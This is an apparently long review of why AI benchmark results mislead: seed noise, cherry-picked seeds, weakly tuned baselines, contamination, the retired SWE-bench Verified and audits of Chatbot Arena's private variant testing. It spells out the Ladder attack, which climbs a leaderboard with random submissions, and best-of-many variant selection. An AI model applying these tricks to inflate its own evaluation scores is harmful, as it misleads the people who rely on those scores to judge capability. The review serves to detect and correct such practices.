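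The researchers had already spent weeks building five new sets of training data to fix an apparent weakness. The differences they had been trying to explain between the resulting models were all smaller than the gap between two seeds. They calculated that they would need about 11 training runs per method to reliably detect a difference of 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect one of 3.2, which they lacked the resources to do. Part of the gap between seeds came from formatting, though. The weakest version left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two.

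Most other recent repeats found much less variation:

- *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model with three seeds. The standard deviation was about 0.3 points on an average of 14 benchmarks, and the new method gained 3.15 points over the old one.
- *MLToolBench* (2026), on agents that build machine-learning systems, reports 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8% for three runs of an existing method. The new method led by 20.8 points on familiar kinds of task and by 5.0 on unfamiliar ones.
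- *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) found standard deviations below 0.5 points for coding models with 32 billion parameters and about 0.7 to 1.0 for models with 7 billion.
- *SD-Search* (2026) trained three search methods with five seeds each. Its own method averaged 42.8%, clearly ahead of one rival at 40.4% but level with another at 42.9%.

*LODESTAR* (2026), which trains a system to choose between candidate answers, separates noise caused by stray numerical differences from noise caused by the seed. Retraining with the same seed moved the average score by 0.1 points, while changing the seed produced a standard deviation of 0.54 points. The method's gain was 1.9 points, larger than either source of noise.

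These checks all appear in papers that propose a method, usually in an appendix. Researchers have little reason to report when their own method fails a check, so the published figures may understate the usual variation. Unusually, Kirouane and Petrocheilos built a paper around a failed check.

For pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text, the best evidence on how much results vary between runs comes from small models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was generally consistent within each size. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, both at the largest size and both with sudden spikes in training error. The largest repetition the paper mentions involved ten models with 7 billion parameters, so these results don't directly show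 how much frontier models would vary.

### Cherry-picked seeds

Concern about seeds began in reinforcement learning, before language models dominated AI research. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam et al., 2017) trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same algorithm, TRPO, changing only the seed. When the runs were split into two groups of five, the group averages differed significantly on a standard test (p = 0.0016), even though the method was identical.

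Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, so a striking division may not be typical. The experiment proves that five seeds can mislead, but not that they usually do. Even so, five was a high number at the time. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reports that every deep reinforcement learning paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five or fewer.

Some researchers also selected which seeds to report. Henderson and colleagues note that recent papers had reported only the top few of several runs, and *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) mentions that several well-known code collections included a tool for finding the best seed. In a computer vision study, *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021), Picard searched thousands of seeds for any that gave radically different results. Picking the best seed can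 raise a reported score noticeably even when most seeds give similar results, because the best of 1,000 scores about 3.2 standard deviations above the average.

Bethard argues in *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) that researchers who want the best possible model should optimize the seed like any other setting. He objects to papers that fix a single seed and call the result replicable, and to papers that vary only the seed when comparing methods. More than half of the 85 language-processing papers he examined had used seeds in one of these two risky ways. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) explains that a comparison becomes unfair when researchers report their own method on the seeds they used to tune it and the older methods on new seeds.

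Few papers reported the statistics readers need to judge whether a result could be due to chance. Bajgar and colleagues searched the 194 papers from a leading 2017 conference and found that only 11 mentioned statistical tests and 11 contained the phrase "confidence interval".

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured how much each source of randomness changes benchmark results. On five tasks, including image recognition and judging the sentiment of film reviews, they repeated the training 200 times for each source while holding the others fixed. The choice of data examples caused the most variance. The model's random starting values usually caused less than half as much, and the search for good settings caused about as much as the starting values. The total noise was about as large as a single published improvement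 recorded on Papers with Code.

Small test sets add to the problem. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) calculated how large a gain must be to have an 80% chance of being detected on GLUE, a collection of language tests. On the smallest test, which has 147 questions, the gain must be 5.3 points, but papers claiming a record had reported gains of 1.7 points on average. On most of the larger tests, typical gains were big enough to detect. Card and colleagues add that a significant result on a small test probably exaggerates the real difference.

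### Weak baselines

Running more seeds would not fix a comparison that favors one method. A baseline, the existing method that a paper compares its own against, is weak if the researchers ran it with poor settings, old code or less effort than they gave their own method. These settings are mostly hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model.

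In an influential language-modelling study, Melis and colleagues gave the LSTM, an older kind of network, the same careful tuning as two newer designs that had supposedly surpassed it. The LSTM performed best. Lucic and colleagues studied image generators, and Musgrave and colleagues studied metric learning (teaching a model which items are similar). Both groups also found that older methods could match newer ones after equal tuning.

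The problem has continued with large language models. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) studied LoRA, a popular method that fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added parameters. Later papers proposed variants of LoRA. The DoRA paper reported a 37.2% improvement over LoRA on commonsense questions, and the LoFT paper reported a further 40.0% improvement over DoRA. Of 64 papers proposing LoRA variants, 46 used a single fixed learning rate.

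Lee and colleagues tuned LoRA and nine variants separately on models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters. The best learning rates differed by up to a factor of ten between methods, so a rate that suited one could work poorly for another. With a good rate for each, all ten methods performed within 1 to 2% of each other.

Part of a reported gain can also remain after equal tuning. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training. Developers of new optimizers had claimed to train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. Many had copied AdamW's settings from GPT-3's recipe, and Wen and colleagues found that correcting the learning rate alone could double AdamW's speed on a small model. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best new optimizers were up to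 1.4 times as fast on small models and about 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion parameters.

Researchers sometimes catch weak comparisons in their own work. An early version of the benchmark in *When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities* (2026) showed gains of 41 points on three audio datasets. The gains disappeared when the researchers added a well-tuned older method to the comparison.

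When each team tunes only its own method, a series of papers can appear to show steady progress while nothing improves. Suppose careful tuning would bring every method in a field to 80%. One team runs the old method with default settings, gets 75%, tunes its own method to 80% and reports a gain of 5 points. The next team runs the first team's method with default settings on its own version of the task, again gets 75%, and reports another 5 points. After four such papers, the literature contains 20 points of claimed improvement, but the best achievable score is still 80%.

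A chart of record scores would stay flat at 80% in this example, which is a good reason to measure progress from scores rather than by adding up claimed gains. The chart can still overstate progress if researchers tune more carefully each year. The record might rise from 75% to 80% even though the oldest method could have reached 80% from the start. All the scores would be genuine, but the early ones would understate what existing methods could do.

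### Gains much larger than the noise

These effects matter little when comparing frontier models a generation or more apart, because the models improve by many times more than the noise. Suppose an analyst has one score a year for five years, each with a standard deviation of 1.5 points from randomness in the test runs. The fitted slope then has a standard error of about 0.5 points a year, which is small compared with a trend of 20 points a year. The noise biases the slope only if selection changes over the years.

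Results on small reasoning models also support the reply. Hochlehnert and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the field still lacked a reliable way to improve models like R1-Distill with reinforcement learning. Later that year, *JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to raise the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model's score on AIME'24 from 29.9% to 52.6%, averaged over 32 answers per question. The model's average across nine mathematics tests rose from 37.7% to 54.9%. The starting AIME'24 score of 29.9% was close to the 28.7% in the earlier rerun, so a difference in testing cannot explain the gain.

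The same experiment also shows that the reply is partly wrong. The jump from the starting model was real, but much of the complexity that earlier papers had credited for such jumps was apparently unnecessary. He et al. used a single stage of training with fixed settings and slightly outperformed ProRL-V2, which used nine stages and twice as much computing power. Their model led by 1.8 points on the nine-test average and by 0.7 on AIME'24, which is too little to rank the two models on that exam.

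The reply is also weak for models ranked next to each other on a leaderboard, for models that differ by a few questions on a short exam, and for benchmarks where the best scores have nearly stopped rising. On SWE-bench Verified, Devstral-2 beat an older model, DeepSWE-preview, by 32 points with the same scaffold, and no choice of runs could reverse that. But if two models' scores each have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between single runs has a standard deviation of 2.1, so a 2-point lead could easily reverse on a repeat. Bjarnason and colleagues therefore warn that claimed improvements of 2 to 3 points may be noise.

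Even a large gain can also result from an error that a rerun repeats. If developers have fitted their models to a test's questions, the models will score just as well on those questions with a new seed, so researchers need new questions to measure how much of the gain is real.

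## Experiments with newly written test questions

Researchers can measure how much years of use have inflated a benchmark's scores by writing new questions of the same kind and testing both older and newer models on them. They first tried this on image classifiers and found that reusing test sets had inflated scores far less than is theoretically possible. Language models are more vulnerable to this inflation because their training data may contain the test questions.

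### Climbing a leaderboard with random answers

The company Kaggle runs competitions in which entrants predict hidden labels, such as a yes or no for each of several thousand cases. A public leaderboard shows each entry's score on some of the labels, and the final ranking depends on the rest. Entrants who use their public scores to design the next entry may gradually fit it to the public labels without making it better at predicting others. Statisticians call this adaptive overfitting.

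Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that climbs the public leaderboard without using the data at all:

1. Submit many lists of random yes-or-no answers.
2. Keep every list that scores above 50%.
3. For each case, submit the answer that most of the kept lists give.

With 4,000 public labels, the average kept list is right about 50.6% of the time. Each list is therefore very weak evidence about the hidden labels, but a majority vote combines many lists into stronger evidence. After 400 random lists, the combined entry should score about 57%, compared with about 52% for the luckiest single list. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 4,000 public labels and 8,000 others. The combined entry's public score rose with more submissions, but it did no better than chance on the other labels. The bias grows in proportion to √(k/n) for k submissions and n labels, which is the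 worst case that Mania and colleagues warned about.

Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, gives entrants less information by reporting a new score only if it beats their previous best by a set margin. Otherwise, it shows the previous best again, so the attacker learns nothing from most random lists. Each new best also makes the next one harder to reach, so k random lists yield only about log k useful scores. The bias therefore grows no faster than √(log k/n), the same rate as for k models fixed in advance.

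They also prove a weaker guarantee, that the error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) whatever strategy the entrant uses. Scores run from 0 to 1, so with a margin of η the Ladder can announce only about 1/η improvements. The entrant learns only from those announcements, which limits how many different sequences of entries they could end up submitting. With enough labels, the scores of all those possible entries are probably close to their true values at once.

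The guarantee weakens if entrants open several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of labels needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. AI companies don't need extra accounts, because they can run most public benchmarks privately as often as they like.

Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers may follow the Ladder's rule without meaning to, if they only check whether a new model scores well above the previous best. In the textbook chapter *Datasets*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan call this the leaderboard principle. They argue that publication bias protects the benchmark from overfitting because it leads researchers to publish only significant improvements. The protection is probably incomplete, because a developer who sees every private score can still fit a model to the test, whereas the Ladder hides small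 gains from the developer too.

### New test sets for image classifiers

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) measured how much overfitting had happened on CIFAR-10, which has tiny pictures in ten categories, and ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. Researchers had used both image-recognition benchmarks intensively for almost ten years. The team collected new images from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions, and built new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They then tested models spanning a decade of research.

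Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the ranking barely changed:

| Benchmark | Model | Old score (%) | New score (%) | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet | 88.5 | 77.5 | 30 | 30 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 1 | 1 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |
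| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | NASNet-A Large | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet Large | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |

The new scores followed the old ones along a nearly straight line:

CIFAR-10: new score = 1.69 × old score − 72.7

ImageNet: new score = 1.11 × old score − 20.2

A trend fitted to the new ImageNet scores is therefore about 1.11 times as steep as one fitted to the old scores. The constant, −20.2, affects only the level. The later models lost the least accuracy on the new images. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old images, the later models would have lost the most, because their designers had the most past results to learn from.

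Recht and colleagues conclude that scores dropped because the new images were slightly harder. The drops were too large to be due to chance, since the 95% margin of error on the new test sets was only about one point. When they built an ImageNet test from only the easiest of their candidate images, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the original test. However, a new test set cannot fully separate overfitting from a change in difficulty. Later models might have overfitted more but also coped better with hard images, and the two effects would partly cancel.

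The old and new ImageNet images give similar estimates of progress, though they agree slightly less on the log-odds scale. From AlexNet to PNASNet, accuracy rose by 26.4 percentage points on the old images and 28.2 on the new ones, so the old test slightly understated progress. In log-odds, the rise was 1.32 on the old images and 1.20 on the new ones, so the old test overstated progress by about 10%. The choice of images affected the scores themselves far more than the measured improvement. Recht and colleagues estimated that the drop in accuracy on the new images was equivalent to about five years of progress. An analyst who compared last year's models on the old images with this year's models on the new ones would therefore have seen a large drop in accuracy, even though models were steadily improving.

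Kaggle competitions avoid the problem of one test set being harder than the other, because the company usually splits the test data into public and private sets at random. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In the 34 that Kaggle scored by accuracy, the average difference was usually within two points, and the private score was higher as often as the public one. Five competitions had larger gaps, but four of these had very small test sets (one drew all its data from seven people) and the fifth had not split its data randomly.

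The best entries showed somewhat more overfitting, but among the top 10% of entries in the most popular accuracy competitions, the gap was at most about one point. One of those competitions had received more than 35,000 submissions.

Two features of Kaggle make this result less reassuring for today's benchmarks. The company limits how often entrants can submit, although Roelofs and colleagues doubt that this matters much. More importantly, many of its test sets are very large. The researchers suggest at least 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for protection against adaptive overfitting, but SWE-bench Verified has only 500.

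### Contamination and training for the test

ImageNet-era classifiers learned from a fixed training set that excluded the test images. Language models learn from vast amounts of web text, and many benchmark questions are on the web, sometimes with their answers. Developers commonly delete training documents that share too many word sequences with a benchmark, but this filter can miss paraphrases and translations.

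Developers can also prepare a model for a test without showing it any of the questions. For a multiple-choice benchmark, they might add thousands of other multiple-choice questions to the training data. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) describe a growing set of such practices and say they are not malpractice. But they argue that one family of models may look better than another merely because it had more of this preparation.

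If developers prepare their models for tests more thoroughly each year, part of the upward trend in scores comes from that preparation. New questions in the same format will not reveal this, because the preparation helps with them too. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model the same extra training on the task before testing it.

### New grade-school problems

Researchers can still detect memorization by writing new questions. OpenAI released GSM8k, a set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren, in 2021. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues hired people to write similar problems without using language models. They kept 1,205 of the 2,108 drafts and called the set GSM1k.

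"A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic" reports more careful difficulty matching than usual between GSM8k and a set of new problems. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8k, did about equally well on both sets. Harder questions are therefore unlikely to explain a large drop in a newer model's score on the new problems.

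Accuracy fell by up to 8 points, with a clear pattern by family:

| Model family | Result on the new problems |
|---|---|
| Phi, Mistral | Lower scores for almost every version and size |
| Yi, Xwin, Gemma, CodeLlama | The same pattern, but weaker |
| GPT, Claude, Gemini | Little or no drop |

Some Claude models did slightly better on the new problems. A pattern of drops across a model family is stronger evidence of overfitting than any single drop, since a score of 80% on 1,205 questions has a standard error of about 1.2 points. Overfitted models could still reason. Phi-2, for example, scored 6 points lower on the new problems but solved more than half of them.

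Zhang and colleagues checked whether memorization explained the drops by measuring the probability each model assigned to the text of the old test questions. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the most overfitted models, Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL, showed little sign of having been trained on the questions. Its developers may have overfitted it indirectly, for example through training data that resembled the benchmark.

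These results imply that contamination would have caused almost no error in a chart of the best scores in 2024. In a chart of small open models, some scores would have been several points too high, and the gap between open and closed models would have looked too small. However, grade-school arithmetic may be a poor test of memorization in strong models. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of overfitting, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that its developers filtered the data for that model alone. They think it more likely that strong models can solve such problems whether or not they have seen them. If so, memorization should matter most on tasks at the edge of a model's ability, which also determine which models set record scores.

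Annual exams provide new questions without extra work for testers, but they are short. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' rerun, STILL-3's lead over its starting model shrank from 6.0 points on AIME'24 to 1.7 on AIME'25. With only 30 questions a year, chance could easily account for the drop.

The evidence on coding is more worrying. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, who sorted the questions of two popular coding benchmarks by their similarity to the models' training data. Models scored 32% to 62.5% higher on the most similar questions than on the least similar. Difficulty may explain part of that gap, because common programming problems appear more often on the web and are probably easier.

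### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench is built from bugs that programmers have already fixed in 12 open-source projects. A model is given the bug report and the code from before the fix, and must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that experienced engineers selected from 1,699 candidates. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the company used software tasks to judge how autonomous its models were becoming, as part of its policy on dangerous capabilities.

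Eighteen months later the company stopped reporting the score. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were the cause. Engineers examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Most of the faulty tasks had tests that required details missing from the description, such as a function named "get_annotation". Others tested for additional features that the description had left out.

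Faults like these lower scores. If no model could solve the 82 tasks without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without such knowledge would be 83.6%, and the trend would flatten as scores approached that limit even if models kept improving.

The models had information about some tasks beyond what they were given. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required and that a later version of the software had introduced. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for up to 15 turns. Each model reproduced the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. In one case, Gemini did this when given only the task's identification code.

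OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the record score had risen in six months, although earlier models may have solved some of them too. OpenAI established that models had seen some of the tasks and found evidence that this made success more likely, but it did not estimate how many points memorization added to each model's score. Without those estimates, we can't tell from the audit whether newer models benefited more than older ones, so the resulting error in the slope could be large or small. The faulty tests bias the slope in the opposite direction from memorization.

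Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a harder successor but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an audit by AI agents and researchers found 200 of these tasks broken, and a separate review by engineers found 249.

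The best model passed 587 tasks (80.3%), but by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 were sound. It must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, whether through lenient tests, good guesses or memorization. Even if the rise in the top score included all 249 tasks that the engineers rejected, these would explain only 34 of the 57 points, so at least 23 points came from sound tasks. OpenAI also found much less contamination than in SWE-bench Verified.

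Ganhotra complains that OpenAI did not publish the verdicts on individual tasks from either audit. With those verdicts, outsiders could rescore old and new models on only the sound tasks and see how much the trend changes.

### When rankings survive and scores do not

Moritz Hardt, who helped to invent the Ladder, draws on the image experiments in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He argues that a benchmark's main scientific product is its ranking of models, because rankings, unlike scores, carry over to other datasets. The most demanding test of this idea is *ImageNot* (2024), a dataset of noisy web images that researchers built to be as different as possible from ImageNet except in size. They trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

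A plausible reason the models stayed in much the same order is that the harder images lowered all their scores by a similar amount. Models with nearly equal scores can still change places. On ImageNet, the top model on the original images fell to third on the new ones.

The order of the models is not enough to measure progress, though. Suppose three yearly models score 50%, 60% and 70% on an old test and 50%, 52% and 53% on a new one. The ranking is the same, but progress averages 10 points a year on the old test and 1.5 on the new one. The ImageNet trend held up because the relationship between old and new scores was nearly linear, which is a much stronger result than a stable ranking.

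*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues more broadly that a benchmark score measures performance relative to one dataset, and that any wider conclusion needs further assumptions. Such an assumption has failed before. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan recall that an older method, the support vector machine, rivalled neural networks at recognizing handwritten digits, which helped to reduce interest in neural networks in the 1990s. Neural networks were clearly better on newer benchmarks such as ImageNet.

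Hardt also accepts that the argument is weaker for language models. Nobody outside a company knows what data its model was trained on, so a worse model may rank higher because it was trained specifically for the test. Adding a few weak models to a ranking that combines many tasks can also change the order at the top.

Benchmarks rank models more consistently when every model first receives the same training for each task. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025) compared 61 language models on 24 benchmarks. For the models as released, the average agreement between two benchmarks' rankings was 0.52 on Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. At that level, two benchmarks agree on which of two models is better about 76% of the time. After the models received the same training, tau rose to 0.76, or agreement on about 88% of pairs. The adjusted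 scores describe what a model could do after this training, which may differ from what it does on release. The method also requires permission to fine-tune each model, which companies often don't give for their strongest models.

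## Audits of leaderboards and model announcements

Outsiders can use new test questions to check whether a model fits an old benchmark too closely. To learn how many other versions its developer tested and never mentioned, they have to watch the testing as it happens or compare what different parties published. The most detailed audit of this kind concerns Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by public vote.

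### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site calls this a battle. It turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each competitor a single strength. A model rated R_A beats a model rated R_B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

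A 100-point lead means winning 64% of battles, and a 10-point lead means winning 51.4%. Because visitors keep asking new questions, the leaderboard seemed better protected against contamination and test-set reuse than a fixed benchmark.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined records of about 2 million battles with old copies of the leaderboard, covering 243 models from 42 providers. The site's published data leave out private tests, so the researchers looked for these with a program that ran from January to March 2025. It started about 150 battles a day, 5,864 in all, and asked each anonymous model who had made it. These battles should not have affected the ratings, because the site discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity.

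The program identified 64 private models from ten providers. Meta had 27, Google had 10, Amazon had 7, and academic laboratories had none. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that process images.

These counts are approximate because they depend on the models' replies. Replies from two models that the researchers assigned to Nvidia described them as built on Meta's Llama, so another company's model could have been counted as Meta's if its replies mentioned only Llama. Two of the 27 models attributed to Meta were identified from a single reply each. The counts for other companies may be too low, because replies from 14 private models never identified their makers and the three months happened to cover Meta's preparations for a launch.

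### The Llama 4 case

Meta tested its variants shortly before releasing the Llama 4 family in April 2025. According to the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the variant Meta made public took second place. That variant, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was not the version of Maverick that people could download.

In a statement reproduced by the blogger Willison (2025), the organisers said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to human voters, and that Meta's reading of their policy did not match what they expected from providers. They released more than 2,000 of the battles for the public to inspect, added the downloadable version to the site and promised to change their rules.

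The mistake in this case was to treat the experimental model's rating as a measurement of the model that Meta had released. The winner's curse describes this poorly, because the experimental model may really have pleased voters as much as its rating implied, in which case thousands more votes would have confirmed the rating. On a progress chart, the mistake produces a level error that no statistical correction for luck can remove and that only a test of the released model can reveal.

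### How much the best of many variants gains

The Bradley-Terry method assumes that each rating comes from a fair sample of a model's battles. A provider violates this assumption if it tests several variants and publishes only the highest rating. Singh and colleagues prove that the highest rating is greater on average than a single variant's rating, for any number of independent variants with the same distribution of ratings. This is because one rating falls below a given value with probability F, while all k ratings fall below it with the smaller probability F^k.

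The size of the gain is harder to establish. A summary in the paper puts it at about 100 points for ten variants, but the paper's revised simulation gives only about 50 points for 20 variants. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, the organisers had objected that the original simulation drew ratings from a bell curve whose width determined the result. They also objected that it confused choosing a variant that is really better, which a good benchmark should help developers do, with choosing one that was lucky.

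The formulas in the revised paper can separate the two. After n votes between equally strong models, a rating has a standard error of about 347/√n points, which is 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. If all the variants are equally good, the gain is pure luck and equals 6.3 times m_k, the expected maximum from the best-of-k formula. Each variant faces its own voters and questions, so the reduction for shared test questions hardly applies.

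Now suppose the variants differ in true strength with a standard deviation of 20 points, a value that Singh and colleagues use as an example. The total spread of the ratings is then √(20² + 6.3²), or about 21 points. Luck contributes only 6.3²/21² of the average gain, about 9%, because a better variant usually beats a luckier one:

| Variants tested | Gain if all are equal (all luck) | Gain if true strengths differ | Part of that gain due to luck |
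|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 32 | 3 |
| 27 | 13 | 42 | 4 |
| 50 | 14 | 47 | 4 |

The organisers' own simulation, which started from real Arena data, gave a gain of about 11 points for 50 equally strong variants. Singh and colleagues give 18 for the same case, but they use an approximation, √(2 ln k), that is too high when k, the number of variants, is this small. The two estimates of the effect of luck alone therefore differ only slightly, and both are far below 100 points.

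A released model's rating overstates its strength by only a few points when the variants differ, as the organisers say, but the gain can still mislead people who compare companies, as Singh and colleagues argue. In another of their simulations, a company with weaker models on average outranks a stronger rival because it can test many variants and the rival submits only one. The winning variant is better at pleasing Arena voters but may not be better at anything else.

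As on fixed benchmarks, luck on this scale noticeably distorts a trend line only when progress is slow. If developers had gone from testing one variant per launch to testing 50 equally good ones over two years, luck would have raised the record by about 7 points a year.

### A live test with identical models

Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on the real site in March 2025. They submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names without telling the organisers that the two were identical. One copy received a rating of 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which they also submitted, received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

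LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* attributes the 17-point gap between the two identical models' ratings to ordinary noise, because their intervals overlap. The margins of error are roughly 20 points either way. If they are the usual 95% margins, each rating has a standard error of about 11 points, and two copies of one model should differ by about 12 points on average. The observed gap is therefore unremarkable.

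However, this also supports the researchers' point, because a developer who publishes the better of two ratings is exploiting ordinary noise. At this noise level, doing so with two identical models raises the published rating by about 6 points on average. The 38-point gap between the two versions of the larger model is about 2.2 standard errors, so part of it probably reflects a real difference.

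### Training on Arena requests

A provider whose models appear in many battles also sees many of the visitors' requests. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) together received 29.7%. These requests are useful for training because some recur. Of the requests Cohere received through the site in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

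To measure the benefit, the researchers trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model with the same number of training steps. The share of Arena data in the training mix was 0%, 30% or 70%. They then compared each version with Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the site, using GPT-4o as the judge:

| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard (%) | MMLU score (%) |
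|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The model's win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while its general knowledge did not improve. If human voters had agreed with the judge, the change in win rate would be worth about 200 rating points, far more than a developer could gain from luck. But LMArena objected that no humans voted, so the experiment does not establish a gain on the live leaderboard. The experiment also started with a small model that lost three quarters of its comparisons. A leading company that already trains on millions of its own users' conversations would probably gain much less.

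Training on typical Arena requests is a more serious problem for measuring progress than luck in the ratings. Extra votes remove the luck but not the advantage from this training, because new voters make similar requests. If companies have trained on more of this data each year, ratings have risen faster than general ability.

### Retired models

The Arena stops entering most old models in battles, which makes comparisons across years less reliable. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models appeared in ten or fewer battles on average between early March and late April 2025, though the site's code listed only 47 as retired. Meanwhile, the share of requests in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, and the share about mathematics and coding also grew.

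A model retired in 2023 therefore keeps a rating based on 2023's requests. The Bradley-Terry method links it to a 2025 model through a chain of opponents and assumes that all the models in the chain were compared under the same conditions. In a simulation with four models, the researchers changed the mix of tasks and retired one model halfway through. The final ranking differed from the one produced when all four stayed. The researchers had given the models strengths that varied sharply between tasks, so the simulation shows that retirement can distort a ranking but not that it usually does.

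The slope could be too steep or too shallow as a result. If the old models would do especially badly on today's coding requests, the chart understates how much models have improved at them. Running a few old models against current ones on current requests would settle the question at little expense.

### Interests on both sides and later changes

Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere or its research arm, which competes on the leaderboard with its Command and Aya models. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that their own model appeared in few battles. The organisers have a financial interest too. The site, now called Arena, supports itself partly by selling evaluations to AI companies, according to its *FAQ*.

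The two sides also dispute whether private testing was secret. LMArena pointed to a policy it had published in March 2024 and said any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed. By its count, Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues count six and say Cohere had never tested privately before their experiments.

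In an early reply, the organisers stressed that they publish only the score of the model a company releases. Willison was disappointed that the reply did not address the point he found most interesting, that a company could test dozens of models, publish the best score and quietly withdraw the rest.

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* now compare with them as follows:

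| Recommendation in 2025 | Current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish every variant's score permanently | Arena shares private results only with the provider |
| Cap private variants, for example at three at a time | Several variants allowed, with no published cap |
| Retire open and closed models in equal proportion | No such rule |
| Choose battles that reduce uncertainty most | Usually an equal chance for each public model, with adjustments |
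| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena has also adopted its own safeguards. If a provider tested a model anonymously before release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A provider that wants a score before the official release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and Arena removes the model if the released version differs. This rule addresses what happened with Llama 4. The April 2026 version of Arena's rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, let providers choose a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) for tests of public models. The current version omits the sentence that allowed this.

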